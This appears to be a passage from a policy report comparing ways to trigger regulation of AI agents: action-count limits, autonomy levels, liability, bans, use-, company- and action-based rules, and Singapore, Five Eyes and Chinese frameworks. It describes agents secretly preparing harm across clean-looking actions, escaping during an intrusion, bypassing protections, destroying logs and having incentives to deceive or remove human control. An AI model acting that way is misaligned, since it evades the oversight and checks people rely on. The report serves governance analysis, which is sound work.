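Nobody could test all the sequences that the rule covers. An agent with 20 possible actions has about 10 trillion sequences of length ten, and each added step multiplies that number by 20. Regulators would have to rely on a sample. After n runs without a catastrophe, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million would take roughly three million runs without a catastrophe. A popular product might complete that many runs in a day, and at a rate of one in a million it would average three catastrophes a day.

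Preparation is harder to detect. An agent might spend 999 actions opening accounts and collecting passwords, then use them all in the thousandth. Every run of 999 actions would look clean. Osogami's argument depends on such a run leaving the world in a safe state, from which no single further action could cause a catastrophe. But Osogami counts actions because people cannot observe the state of the world, so they cannot tell from a clean record whether that state is safe or the preparations are complete.

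DeBardeleben describes a milder version of this in everyday operations, where an agent's authority can widen through steps that each look reasonable, and the pattern is visible only across many decisions. DeBardeleben suggests having an independent auditor examine the whole record. An auditor could also strengthen Osogami's rule, but would have to judge what the actions did as well as count them.

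Some of Osogami's objections to measuring inference compute also apply to counting actions. A thousand people can each run an agent below the limit, and a new run can read the notes an earlier one left behind. A limit on the length of a run therefore doesn't necessarily limit how far ahead an agent plans, but it does at least force a pause. A limit of 1,000 would have interrupted the July 2026 intrusion after about 6% of its actions, if the counter still worked after the agent escaped. Osogami suggests that agents track their own actions and shut down at the limit, and lists reliable shutdown as an open question.

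### When one action runs a program

Osogami would exclude any action that is catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. This is practical for the invoice agent, whose owner could read the full list of permitted actions in a minute, but much less practical once the list includes "run this program". Running a program would count as one action even if the program sent 10,000 emails or kept working for a week.

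Osogami answers that an agent is not fit for deployment if its action space is too open-ended to ensure that each action is safe. Applied strictly, this standard would exclude many programming agents already in wide use. Regulators could instead count every outside call that a program makes, such as an email or payment. The firm would then have to monitor the program's connections as well as the agent's requests, and the program would use up the limit much faster.

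Osogami presents the rule as a baseline for further research and would keep training compute as one part of a wider system. In Osogami's view, the length of a sequence of actions does not directly measure risk, but longer sequences generally let an agent achieve more, including more that is dangerous. Malicious users could also find technical ways around the limit, such as splitting up a task. The rule does little about ordinary accidents, because a mistake such as the firm's agent paying £18,400 instead of £1,840 takes only one action.

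### Autonomy levels and certificates

An operation-based trigger can also be defined by what the user can do while the agent works. Feng and colleagues propose five levels, each giving the user a role with different controls. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important step. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

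Developers can change a system's level of autonomy without changing the model, which gives a trigger based on autonomy an advantage over one based on training compute. A developer that adds an approval step to avoid a duty keeps the same model and gives the user some control, whereas one that cuts training compute to avoid a duty usually gets a worse model.

Feng and colleagues suggest *autonomy certificates* as one use of the levels. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. This body could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and agents could then read.

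A certificate would cover only the setup that the outside body tested. If the kitchen-equipment firm connected its agent to the customer database, it would need to renew the certificate, although minor changes might get a faster review. This could become a heavy burden, because thousands of firms might adapt the same agent in different ways, and each version could need its own certificate. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that testing and certification before use tend to be specific to one regulated activity, such as driving, whereas agentic AI is a general-purpose technology that people customise for individual applications.

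Feng and colleagues propose assigning levels through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting steps, then with more involvement each round. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level. But how much help it needs depends partly on its ability. With a better model, the same agent might reach the target alone and move up a level, even if the firm changed none of its approval settings. This difficulty is common, since Lassiter and Bent found that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

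The highest levels of autonomy can also be very close in practice. Feng and colleagues see similar risks in an agent that earns money by itself and one that fails alone but succeeds once a user gives a simple approval. A duty that applied only to the first agent would exclude the second because of that one approval.

### Using autonomy to assign liability

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, uses levels of autonomy to help decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. Interface argues that a model's risk depends on where it operates and how much control the user keeps, as well as on its capabilities. Rules for particular uses, such as hiring, have a different weakness, which is that one general-purpose agent may do many kinds of work.

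The brief's five levels reflect how broad the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. The approach follows British law on automated vehicles, which moves liability away from the occupant when the vehicle is driving itself. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user is mostly liable. At level 5, it acts with very little human involvement, and the developer bears more of the liability. The brief is inconsistent about level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at that level, but in its main text the user is still in charge.

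The levels could also affect which kind of liability applies. Under negligence law, an injured person usually has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the responsible party pays even if it was careful. Interface suggests that level 5 agents might be dangerous enough for strict liability, and that level 4 agents might be too if their built-in checks don't reduce the risk enough. Developers would then have a financial reason to add approval steps and other controls.

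Users might have the opposite incentive. If less control always meant less liability, the kitchen-equipment firm could protect itself by removing the payment checkpoint and no longer monitoring the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Noam Kolt's similar objection to existing agency law, under which an operator might avoid liability by failing to control its AI agent. Kolt would instead divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Interface also recognises the problem and says that users should remain responsible for choosing and deploying an agent with care.

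The EU has a form of strict liability that does not depend on how autonomous an agent is, so claimants do not have to prove its autonomy. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for software defects, including those that arise as a system learns after deployment. Member states have until December 2026 to adopt it into national law. If a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume a defect once the claimant has shown damage. However, a harmful action is not always the result of a defect, since an agent might carry out a careless instruction exactly as its developer intended.

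Liability also applies only after harm has occurred. The prospect of paying damages can make a firm more careful, but DeBardeleben argues that something in the system still has to stop the harmful action at the time. Compensation would come too late for the catastrophes that concern Osogami.

### Proposals to prohibit some agents

Some researchers would go further and rule out the most autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define full autonomy as "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They reviewed research, products, surveys and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency.

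Their scale depends on how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the software only processes the model's output. At the next three levels, the model controls which path the program takes, then how it uses a tool, then whether it continues to another step. At these four levels, developers decide which functions exist and can, for example, block contact with outside parties. At the fifth, the model creates new functions, so it can cause security breaches that the developers did not foresee. Osogami's count of actions also becomes unreliable at this level, since one action may run a whole program.

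Mitchell and colleagues find that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient but increases risks to safety, security and privacy. Individually safe operations can combine in harmful ways. They also cite a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control. Their evidence is a structured review, which does not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Feng and colleagues also think the risks of the top level of autonomy in their scale may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow for exceptions, such as a closed simulation or work so complex that human involvement would make the result worse.

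The word "autonomous" covers different systems on different scales:

| Scale | What determines the level | Highest level | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The user can only watch or switch the agent off | Certificates |
| Interface | Breadth of tasks, control and access to outside systems | The agent acts with minimal human involvement and very open access | Liability |
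| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program's course the model controls | The model writes and runs new code | Deciding which agents not to develop |

If the invoice agent has five fixed tools and runs with no human involvement except an off-switch, it is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale but only at the fourth level of Mitchell and colleagues', because people chose its tools. If it can write and run any program but the owner approves each one, it is at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and no higher than the fourth level of Feng and colleagues'. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives a third scale, adapted from the levels used for automated vehicles, and notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. A law that applied to "fully autonomous agents" would need to define the term.

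In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a ban based on a different feature. It would cover *long-term planning agents*, which are designed to choose plans by estimating how well each will serve a goal over a long period. One example is an agent trained by reward to succeed at distant goals. If people might one day withhold the reward, a sufficiently advanced agent has an incentive to deceive them or remove their control. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, for the same reasons that Osogami gives. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

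It is difficult to decide which agents are capable enough to be dangerous. In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen suggested listing the abilities that would let an agent escape human control, then estimating the resources and type of training needed to produce them. Cohen called training compute a crude way to do this, and was unsure whether the threshold should be a number of operations with twenty-odd or thirty-odd zeros. Systems that only imitate people could be exempt. Cohen accepted that the ban would also cover some harmless agents.

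This proposal is therefore only partly about how a system operates. It covers only agents designed for long-term planning, but it uses training resources to identify the dangerous ones. It also applies when a developer builds the agent, so a firm could not avoid it by promising to run the agent for only 50 actions at a time. Osogami shares the concern about long-term planning but would permit short runs and extend them as evidence accumulated.

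Whether short runs would be safe depends partly on what the agent's training rewards. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and earns reward only for what happens before the door opens. It would have no incentive to influence the world afterwards, though Cohen acknowledges that this isolation would be inconvenient for many businesses. Limiting an agent's actions from outside does not remove that incentive, because an agent limited to 50 actions today but rewarded for results next year could still use those actions to prepare for them.

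## Triggers based on the use, the company, the single action or a combination

Lawmakers have alternatives to triggers based on a model's abilities or how someone runs it. They could rely on duties that depend on the use, such as a hospital's duty to give its patients proper care whether it ranks them with a language model, a spreadsheet or a nurse's judgement. They could also regulate the few companies that train the most advanced models, require proof before certain actions, or combine several tests.

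### Regulating the use

Supporters of use-based rules argue that harm depends mostly on context. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares Ford F-150 pickups that experienced drivers take down a narrow street at 10 mph with Fiats that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90 mph. The Fiats are far more dangerous, although the Fords are heavier and more powerful. Similarly, a small model in a sensitive job may do more harm than a large one in a research laboratory.

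The analogy supports operation-based triggers at least as well, because speed and the driver's experience are facts about how someone runs a vehicle. A use-based rule would separate a school bus from a delivery van. The EU's AI Act, for example, has a list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that includes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy but excludes those that detect financial fraud. A bank could build both systems on the same model and run them in the same way, but the heavier duties would apply only to the one that judges creditworthiness.

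Frazier and Reddie would judge a system largely by whether its training data suit the job. A model trained on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may be unreliable on the records of a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa, however much compute was used to train it. They suggest ratings, like the age ratings on video games, based on what developers disclose about their data. They also accept that a compute threshold could prompt closer scrutiny. Suitable data solve only part of the problem for agents, since the kitchen-equipment firm's agent could have been trained on millions of real invoices and still pay the wrong supplier.

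This approach is practical because much of the law already exists. Suppose the firm's agent refuses a refund that consumer law guarantees. According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, a business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

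California has removed a defence that might have weakened this kind of responsibility. Since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), the company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

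The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar position. A January 2026 ICO report, quoted in JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, said that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data, and that they can control what an agent may do and which information it can reach. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes compliance with data protection law as a minimum for anyone who develops or deploys an agent.

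On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of AI agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that the autonomy of AI agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, notes that these were enquiries and that the ICO had not found anyone in breach.

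Under this approach, the duties are the same however autonomous the system is. Regulators therefore don't have to measure autonomy, but they still need to know whom the duties bind. The ICO asked for evidence by 20 November on six themes, which include security, logging and who counts as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). If the kitchen-equipment firm's agent sends a customer's address to a courier's agent, which passes it to a third agent, it may be clear that the law binds someone but unclear whom.

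Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. The ICO has also said that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with UK data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that some of the most worrying dangers, such as a model that deceives people, would arise during training, and that the business using the model could rarely detect them. Lawmakers would also have to predict the risky uses of a technology whose uses keep growing.

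Use-based rules can be expensive as well, because many more organisations use AI than train it. Texas's HB 1709, a bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and other services. An employer that merely advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, but they also say the bill exempted small businesses that use AI, so the problem would have fallen on larger employers.

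### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the trigger. In their sample wording, duties apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The research must aim at models that handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. Lawmakers could change the sum, count only spending on computing, or combine the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

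The best argument for a trigger based on a company's spending is that companies change more slowly than models. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini alongside its o1 model. O1-mini was far smaller but beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan believe that it was almost certainly below the compute threshold in a California bill of that year. A spending trigger would have applied to OpenAI regardless of the model's size.

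A company-based law would also avoid disputes about when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers constantly retrain, combine and add tools to existing models, so a duty to report on each "new model" has to specify which changes count. A developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability it has found in any of its systems. It would report separately if it made a decision between reports that was likely to increase the danger substantially.

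Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A foreign spy might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the software that monitors safety. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the developer's trading strategy and staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks, whose products can become unsafe overnight if an internal process fails. Drug law, by contrast, can concentrate on the product because a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later.

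One objection is that a developer could avoid a spending threshold by splitting itself up. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, a developer spending $1.8 billion could assign half to each of two subsidiaries, and neither would pass it. Banking and employment law already treat companies under common control as one, and the same rule here would count the full $1.8 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect bad-faith attempts to be obvious in such a small industry.

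They take a different weakness more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, many of the people who build or run those models will spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, though they think the leading companies would still need special rules. The trigger also doesn't directly affect deployers. A law that used it could require Anthropic to test its models more thoroughly, but would not require the kitchen-equipment firm to keep the approval step before each payment.

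### Requiring proof before an action

An action-based trigger applies when a system is about to do something with serious consequences. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes letting an agent plan freely while removing its power to carry out certain actions by itself. Before each of these actions, independent sources must confirm that the necessary conditions hold. The proposal is for software that organisations would install, but a law could require something similar for a list of actions.

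Suppose such a law covered payments, and the kitchen-equipment firm's agent misread an invoice for £1,840 as £18,400.

1. The agent tells a separate control service, the "hub", that it wants to pay the supplier £18,400. The hub replies with a unique code and a list of the proofs it needs.
2. The agent asks the accounting system for the amount of the order and asks the bank who owns the account. Each replies with a digitally signed statement that includes the code and an expiry time.
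3. The agent passes the statements to the hub, which checks the signatures, the code and the expiry times, and makes sure that no proof is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule: pay only if the amount matches the order and the account belongs to the supplier. The order was for £1,840, so the hub refuses.
5. The hub records the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

The agent cannot forge a statement, because it does not hold the keys that the accounting system and the bank use to sign. It also cannot reuse a proof from an earlier payment, because each payment has its own code. The hub stops the mistake without the owner having to look at the invoice, whereas Osogami's limit on the number of actions would miss it.

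Salfeld-Nebgen's examples are releasing software and prescribing medicines. An agent could release a program only if automated tests had passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two reviewers had approved it, and a scan had found no serious security flaws. To prescribe a controlled drug, it would need a check of the patient's record, a check for dangerous drug interactions, and proof of a valid prescribing licence.

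Salfeld-Nebgen's main argument is that society already controls powerful people by checking their actions. Pharmacies and regulators require certain facts to be true before a patient receives a controlled drug, but they do not monitor the doctor's reasoning. However, doctors must also qualify before they can practise, and the licence check on a prescription depends on that earlier judgement about the person. The precedent therefore supports checking both actions and the people who take them, but does not show that checking actions alone would be enough.

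Someone has to decide which actions need proof. If a law covered only payments above £1,000, the agent could pay £1,840 in two instalments of £920 without any proof. A harmful plan may also consist entirely of permitted steps, each with the required proof, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the system would not prevent this. The hub checks who signed a statement but not whether it is true, so a careless or compromised source can defeat the rule. Facts may also change between the check and the action.

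Each proof adds delay and engineering work, which is reasonable for a controlled drug but probably excessive for a routine email. Salfeld-Nebgen has built only a proof of concept, so it is too early to compare this burden with the losses the system might prevent. The trigger also does little to prevent harm from dangerous information. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon takes no action in an outside system, and the person who follows the instructions will not ask the hub for permission.

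### Combining tests

Lawmakers who combine triggers have to decide whether a duty requires all the conditions or any one of them. A duty that applies only if a model is above the compute threshold *and* runs without supervision would exclude a harmless chatbot built on a large model, but it would also exclude a small, unsupervised model with free access to a bank account. If either condition were enough, the duty would cover both. A graded trigger avoids this choice by adding duties as the number of risk factors grows. Using a frontier model in a closed setting could then bring light duties, with heavier ones once somebody gave it tools and stopped supervising it.

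EU law already has a loose combined test. The European Commission's criteria for designating individual models, listed in the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include training compute, test results, autonomy and access to tools. The annex gives no formula for weighing these criteria, and designation imposes duties on the model's developer.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, provide explicit arithmetic. They designed their scheme for organisations that need to decide how strictly to control an agent. The user scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

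- how independently it acts, how widely its decisions apply, and whether its actions build on one another;
- what it is allowed to do, how many systems it reaches, and how many people a failure could affect;
- how long it keeps its memory, whether anyone can undo its actions, and whether it controls other agents;
- how sensitive its data are, whether it combines data in revealing ways, and how data could leave the system.

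The scores place an agent in one of three tiers. An agent is low-risk if it scores 1 on everything. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is high-risk if it scores 3 on anything, or if it is at the highest of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. High-risk agents need measures such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators.

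Liu and colleagues apply the scheme to a typical decision-support tool, which gives advice while a person makes the final choice. Its twelve scores are:

1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 17

17 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.42

The average is below 1.5, but the tool is high-risk because it scores 3 for data sensitivity. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that many low scores could not hide one serious danger. The average can't help to separate low risk from medium, although they write that it does, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and a single such score already rules out the low tier. The highest of the twelve scores therefore determines the tier on its own.

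This makes the scheme strict. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four are high-risk and three are medium-risk. Even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject is medium-risk. The kitchen-equipment firm's agent would score 3 for reach because it uses outside companies' systems. It would be high-risk even if the owner approved each payment, so the firm could not lower the agent's tier by supervising it more closely.

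Scores also depend on judgement, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They give a typical payment agent a total of 15, or an average of 1.25, and class it as medium-risk. That total includes a 1 for what the agent may do, a score their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. An agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3. If the payment agent had that authority, its total would be 17 and it would be high-risk.

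None of the twelve dimensions measures the model's capability. A company could replace a weak model with the best one on the market and keep the same score if the agent's access and supervision stayed the same. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment after any change in capabilities, but the assessment has no place to record the improvement. A law whose duties increased with both capability and operating conditions would also need a test of the model's capability.

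### Six systems compared

The comparison below is illustrative. The six systems are hypothetical, and a different assumption about any of them could change the result.

| System | Model and developer | How it runs | Operating conditions present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Frontier model, large developer | Answers one question at a time and keeps no memory | None |
| Payment agent | Small open-weight model, small developer | Pays a shop's bills day and night without approval | Persistence, unsupervised tool access |
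| Research agent | Frontier model, inside the large laboratory that trained it | Plans and runs experiments for three weeks | Persistence, long tasks, unsupervised tool access |
| Warehouse robot | Small model, machinery maker | Carries pallets all day, remembers the layout and chooses its own route | Persistence, physical actuation, unsupervised tool access |
| Cyber agent | Model below the compute threshold, large developer | Spends two days trying to break into a client's network for a security firm | Persistence, long tasks, unsupervised tool access |
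| Hospital triage score | Small model, software firm | Gives each emergency patient a score, which a nurse reads | None |

This section uses the American states' compute threshold as the capability-based trigger and the presence of any of the four operating conditions as the operation-based trigger. The use-based trigger is the EU's definition of a high-risk system. The company-based trigger is Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test, which the developers of the chatbot, the research agent and the cyber agent's model all meet. The action-based trigger covers payments and entry into another organisation's computers. The combined trigger gives one point for a model above the compute threshold and one for each operating condition present, and more points bring heavier duties.

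| System | Capability | Operation | Use | Company | Action | Combined (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Payment agent | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Research agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 4 |
| Warehouse robot | No | Yes | Possibly | No | No | 3 |
| Cyber agent | No | Yes | No | Yes, for the developer | Yes | 3 |
| Hospital triage score | No | No | Yes | No | No | 0 |

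The answer for the robot is "possibly" because it depends on two conditions in the AI Act, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* reproduces. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU laws or a safety component of one, and the product must need an outside assessment. Software that stops the robot when a worker steps in front of it could meet both conditions, but software that only picks the shortest route probably would not.

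The use-based trigger clearly catches only the triage score, which no other trigger catches. Emergency triage is on the EU's list, and the Commission's draft guidance confirms that such systems "may qualify" as high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The score takes no action and needs little computation, but an error could leave a seriously ill patient waiting. ARC would probably put the score in the highest tier because it handles regulated health data, not because the patient might die.

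The research agent, by contrast, has no customers and no regulated use, so a use-based law does not apply to it, but its developer meets both the compute and the company tests. New York's transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, which may be long after the agent starts work in the laboratory. Ball and Ramakrishnan's regular company reports would cover that period.

People who disagree about AI risk would also disagree about which entries in the chatbot's row are mistakes. Someone who worries mainly about help with biological weapons would call the "no" under the operation-based trigger a dangerous miss, while someone who worries about unsupervised agents might call the "yes" under the capability-based trigger a false alarm. The number of systems a trigger catches is therefore not a measure of how good it is.

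Two triggers can both get a "yes" for the cyber agent but place duties on different organisations. The company-based trigger gives duties to the large developer, even though its model is below the compute threshold, but none to the security firm that runs the agent. The action-based trigger gives duties only to the security firm, which would have to prove that its client had agreed to the test before the agent entered the network.

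Lawmakers using the first five triggers separately would need three of them to cover all six systems: use for the triage score, capability or company for the chatbot, and operation for most of the rest. The combined trigger covers five of the systems by itself, but applying it requires facts that different organisations hold. The laboratory has all the facts it needs to score its research agent, but the shop may not know how much compute was used to train its model.

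The combined trigger's weights are also arbitrary. The robot and the cyber agent both score three points, although the robot might injure one worker while the cyber agent could disable a network that thousands of people use. Doubling the point for capability would not change the tie, since neither model is above the compute threshold. Doubling the point for physical actuation would give the robot the higher score.

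## Rules that governments have already written for AI agents

In the first half of 2026, Singapore, China, the United States and several US allies published documents on AI agents, none of which is a statute. The EU's AI Act, which is a statute, has no separate category for agents and covers them only through broader definitions.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. The government's launch notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes it as guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it. IMDA published version 1.5, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

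The framework is for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, whether it builds or buys them. IMDA describes common features of agents rather than defining them strictly: the system plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a user's goal. The model inside can be small or large.

Like Feng and colleagues, IMDA distinguishes what an agent can do from how independently it acts. In IMDA's version, autonomy depends on the agent's instructions as well as on human involvement. An agent that must follow a detailed written procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement, even if no human approves either agent's actions.

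An organisation then weighs a list of risk factors. Some affect how bad a failure would be: the field of work, access to sensitive data, access to outside systems, whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Others affect how likely a failure is, including autonomy, the complexity of the task and reliance on an outside supplier. Access to outside systems affects both, because it lets the agent cause damage elsewhere and lets attackers reach the agent. Persistent memory adds to the risk from sensitive data, since the agent may store that data between sessions. The list is open-ended but does not include the model's capability.

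Actions that look similar can differ in whether they can be undone. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it cannot take back an email to a customer, and a mistaken sale may bind the company to a contract.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might use these factors. Dayos, which makes business software, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

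| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

The same agent therefore has three levels of autonomy, depending on the request. A law that assigned each agent a single level would be hard to apply here. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in software licences but no error rate, so it shows that tiers are workable but not how much safer they make the agent.

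IMDA also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Because people who approve many requests a day may stop paying attention, it recommends regular checks on the approvers, for example on how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA prefers approval steps built into the system to instructions in the prompt, which the agent may "forget". It also advises against leaving OpenClaw unsupervised for long periods, a recommendation that covers both persistence and autonomy.

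Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reported that version 1.5 of Singapore's agentic AI framework added rules for autonomous systems in warehouses, delivery networks and public spaces, but IMDA's own summary of the main changes doesn't mention physical systems. The changes it lists include multi-agent risks, newer communication protocols and two extra risk factors. The framework does mention controlling devices as something an agent's tools might do, so its general advice would apply to an agent running a forklift.

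### The Five Eyes advisory

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies in the other Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), mainly concerns agents built on large language models.

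The agencies are stricter than IMDA. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead of given to an agent. In the same document, they note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so practice has already gone beyond this advice.

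One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the case of the kitchen-equipment firm. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finance system, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

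In another scenario, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change files across the company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, destroying the logs. Its permissions were too broad given who could give it orders. Because a person requested the action, a trigger based only on unsupervised operation might not cover it.

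Much of the agencies' advice therefore concerns permissions. They recommend checking an agent's authority each time it acts, giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, and preventing agents from widening their own access. They also recommend that people be able to watch and interrupt the work, approve important decisions, and reverse actions.

The agencies also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation starts an agent with little freedom, gives it more as evaluations support this, and cuts it back after failures. This resembles Osogami's proposal to lengthen an agent's permitted runs step by step. But the agencies specify no number of actions and give regulators no role, so each organisation decides when it has enough evidence. They advise testing an agent at several levels of autonomy and with different tools and models.

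None of this advice creates a legal duty, but a court in a negligence case might consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. They define agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The Chinese text, reproduced by Sinocism, lists the same five abilities. The definition sets no minimum for training compute or test scores. Because it includes memory, a system that retains nothing between requests might fall outside it.

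According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Opinions call for separating decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. At the kitchen-equipment firm, the owner might choose the suppliers, authorise each payment and let the agent sort the email.

That division is a guess, because the Opinions do not assign particular decisions to the three classes. Geopolitechs says product designers may now face questions about actions such as payments, file deletion, loan approvals and control of industrial equipment. The Opinions also give users the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and to have the final say over them. If an action is irreversible, that final say is of little use unless the user can exercise it before the agent acts.

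A separate provision sets tiers by sector and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulators would decide where organisations may use agents, and could require filings, tests and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Because the tier depends mostly on what the agent is used for, an agent that drafts office memos overnight unsupervised would probably be in the lighter tier, while a closely supervised agent in a sensitive sector could face the heavier one.

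The official sources present the Opinions as policy guidance, although some secondary accounts say that enforcement began in July 2026. Xinhua calls the document "implementation guidelines" and gives no effective date. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) describes it as a measure for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. Many of the document's provisions are instructions to officials to study, explore or improve something. Those on filings and recalls say that regulators will act in accordance with laws, regulations and standards, so the power to compel a company has to come from those rules.

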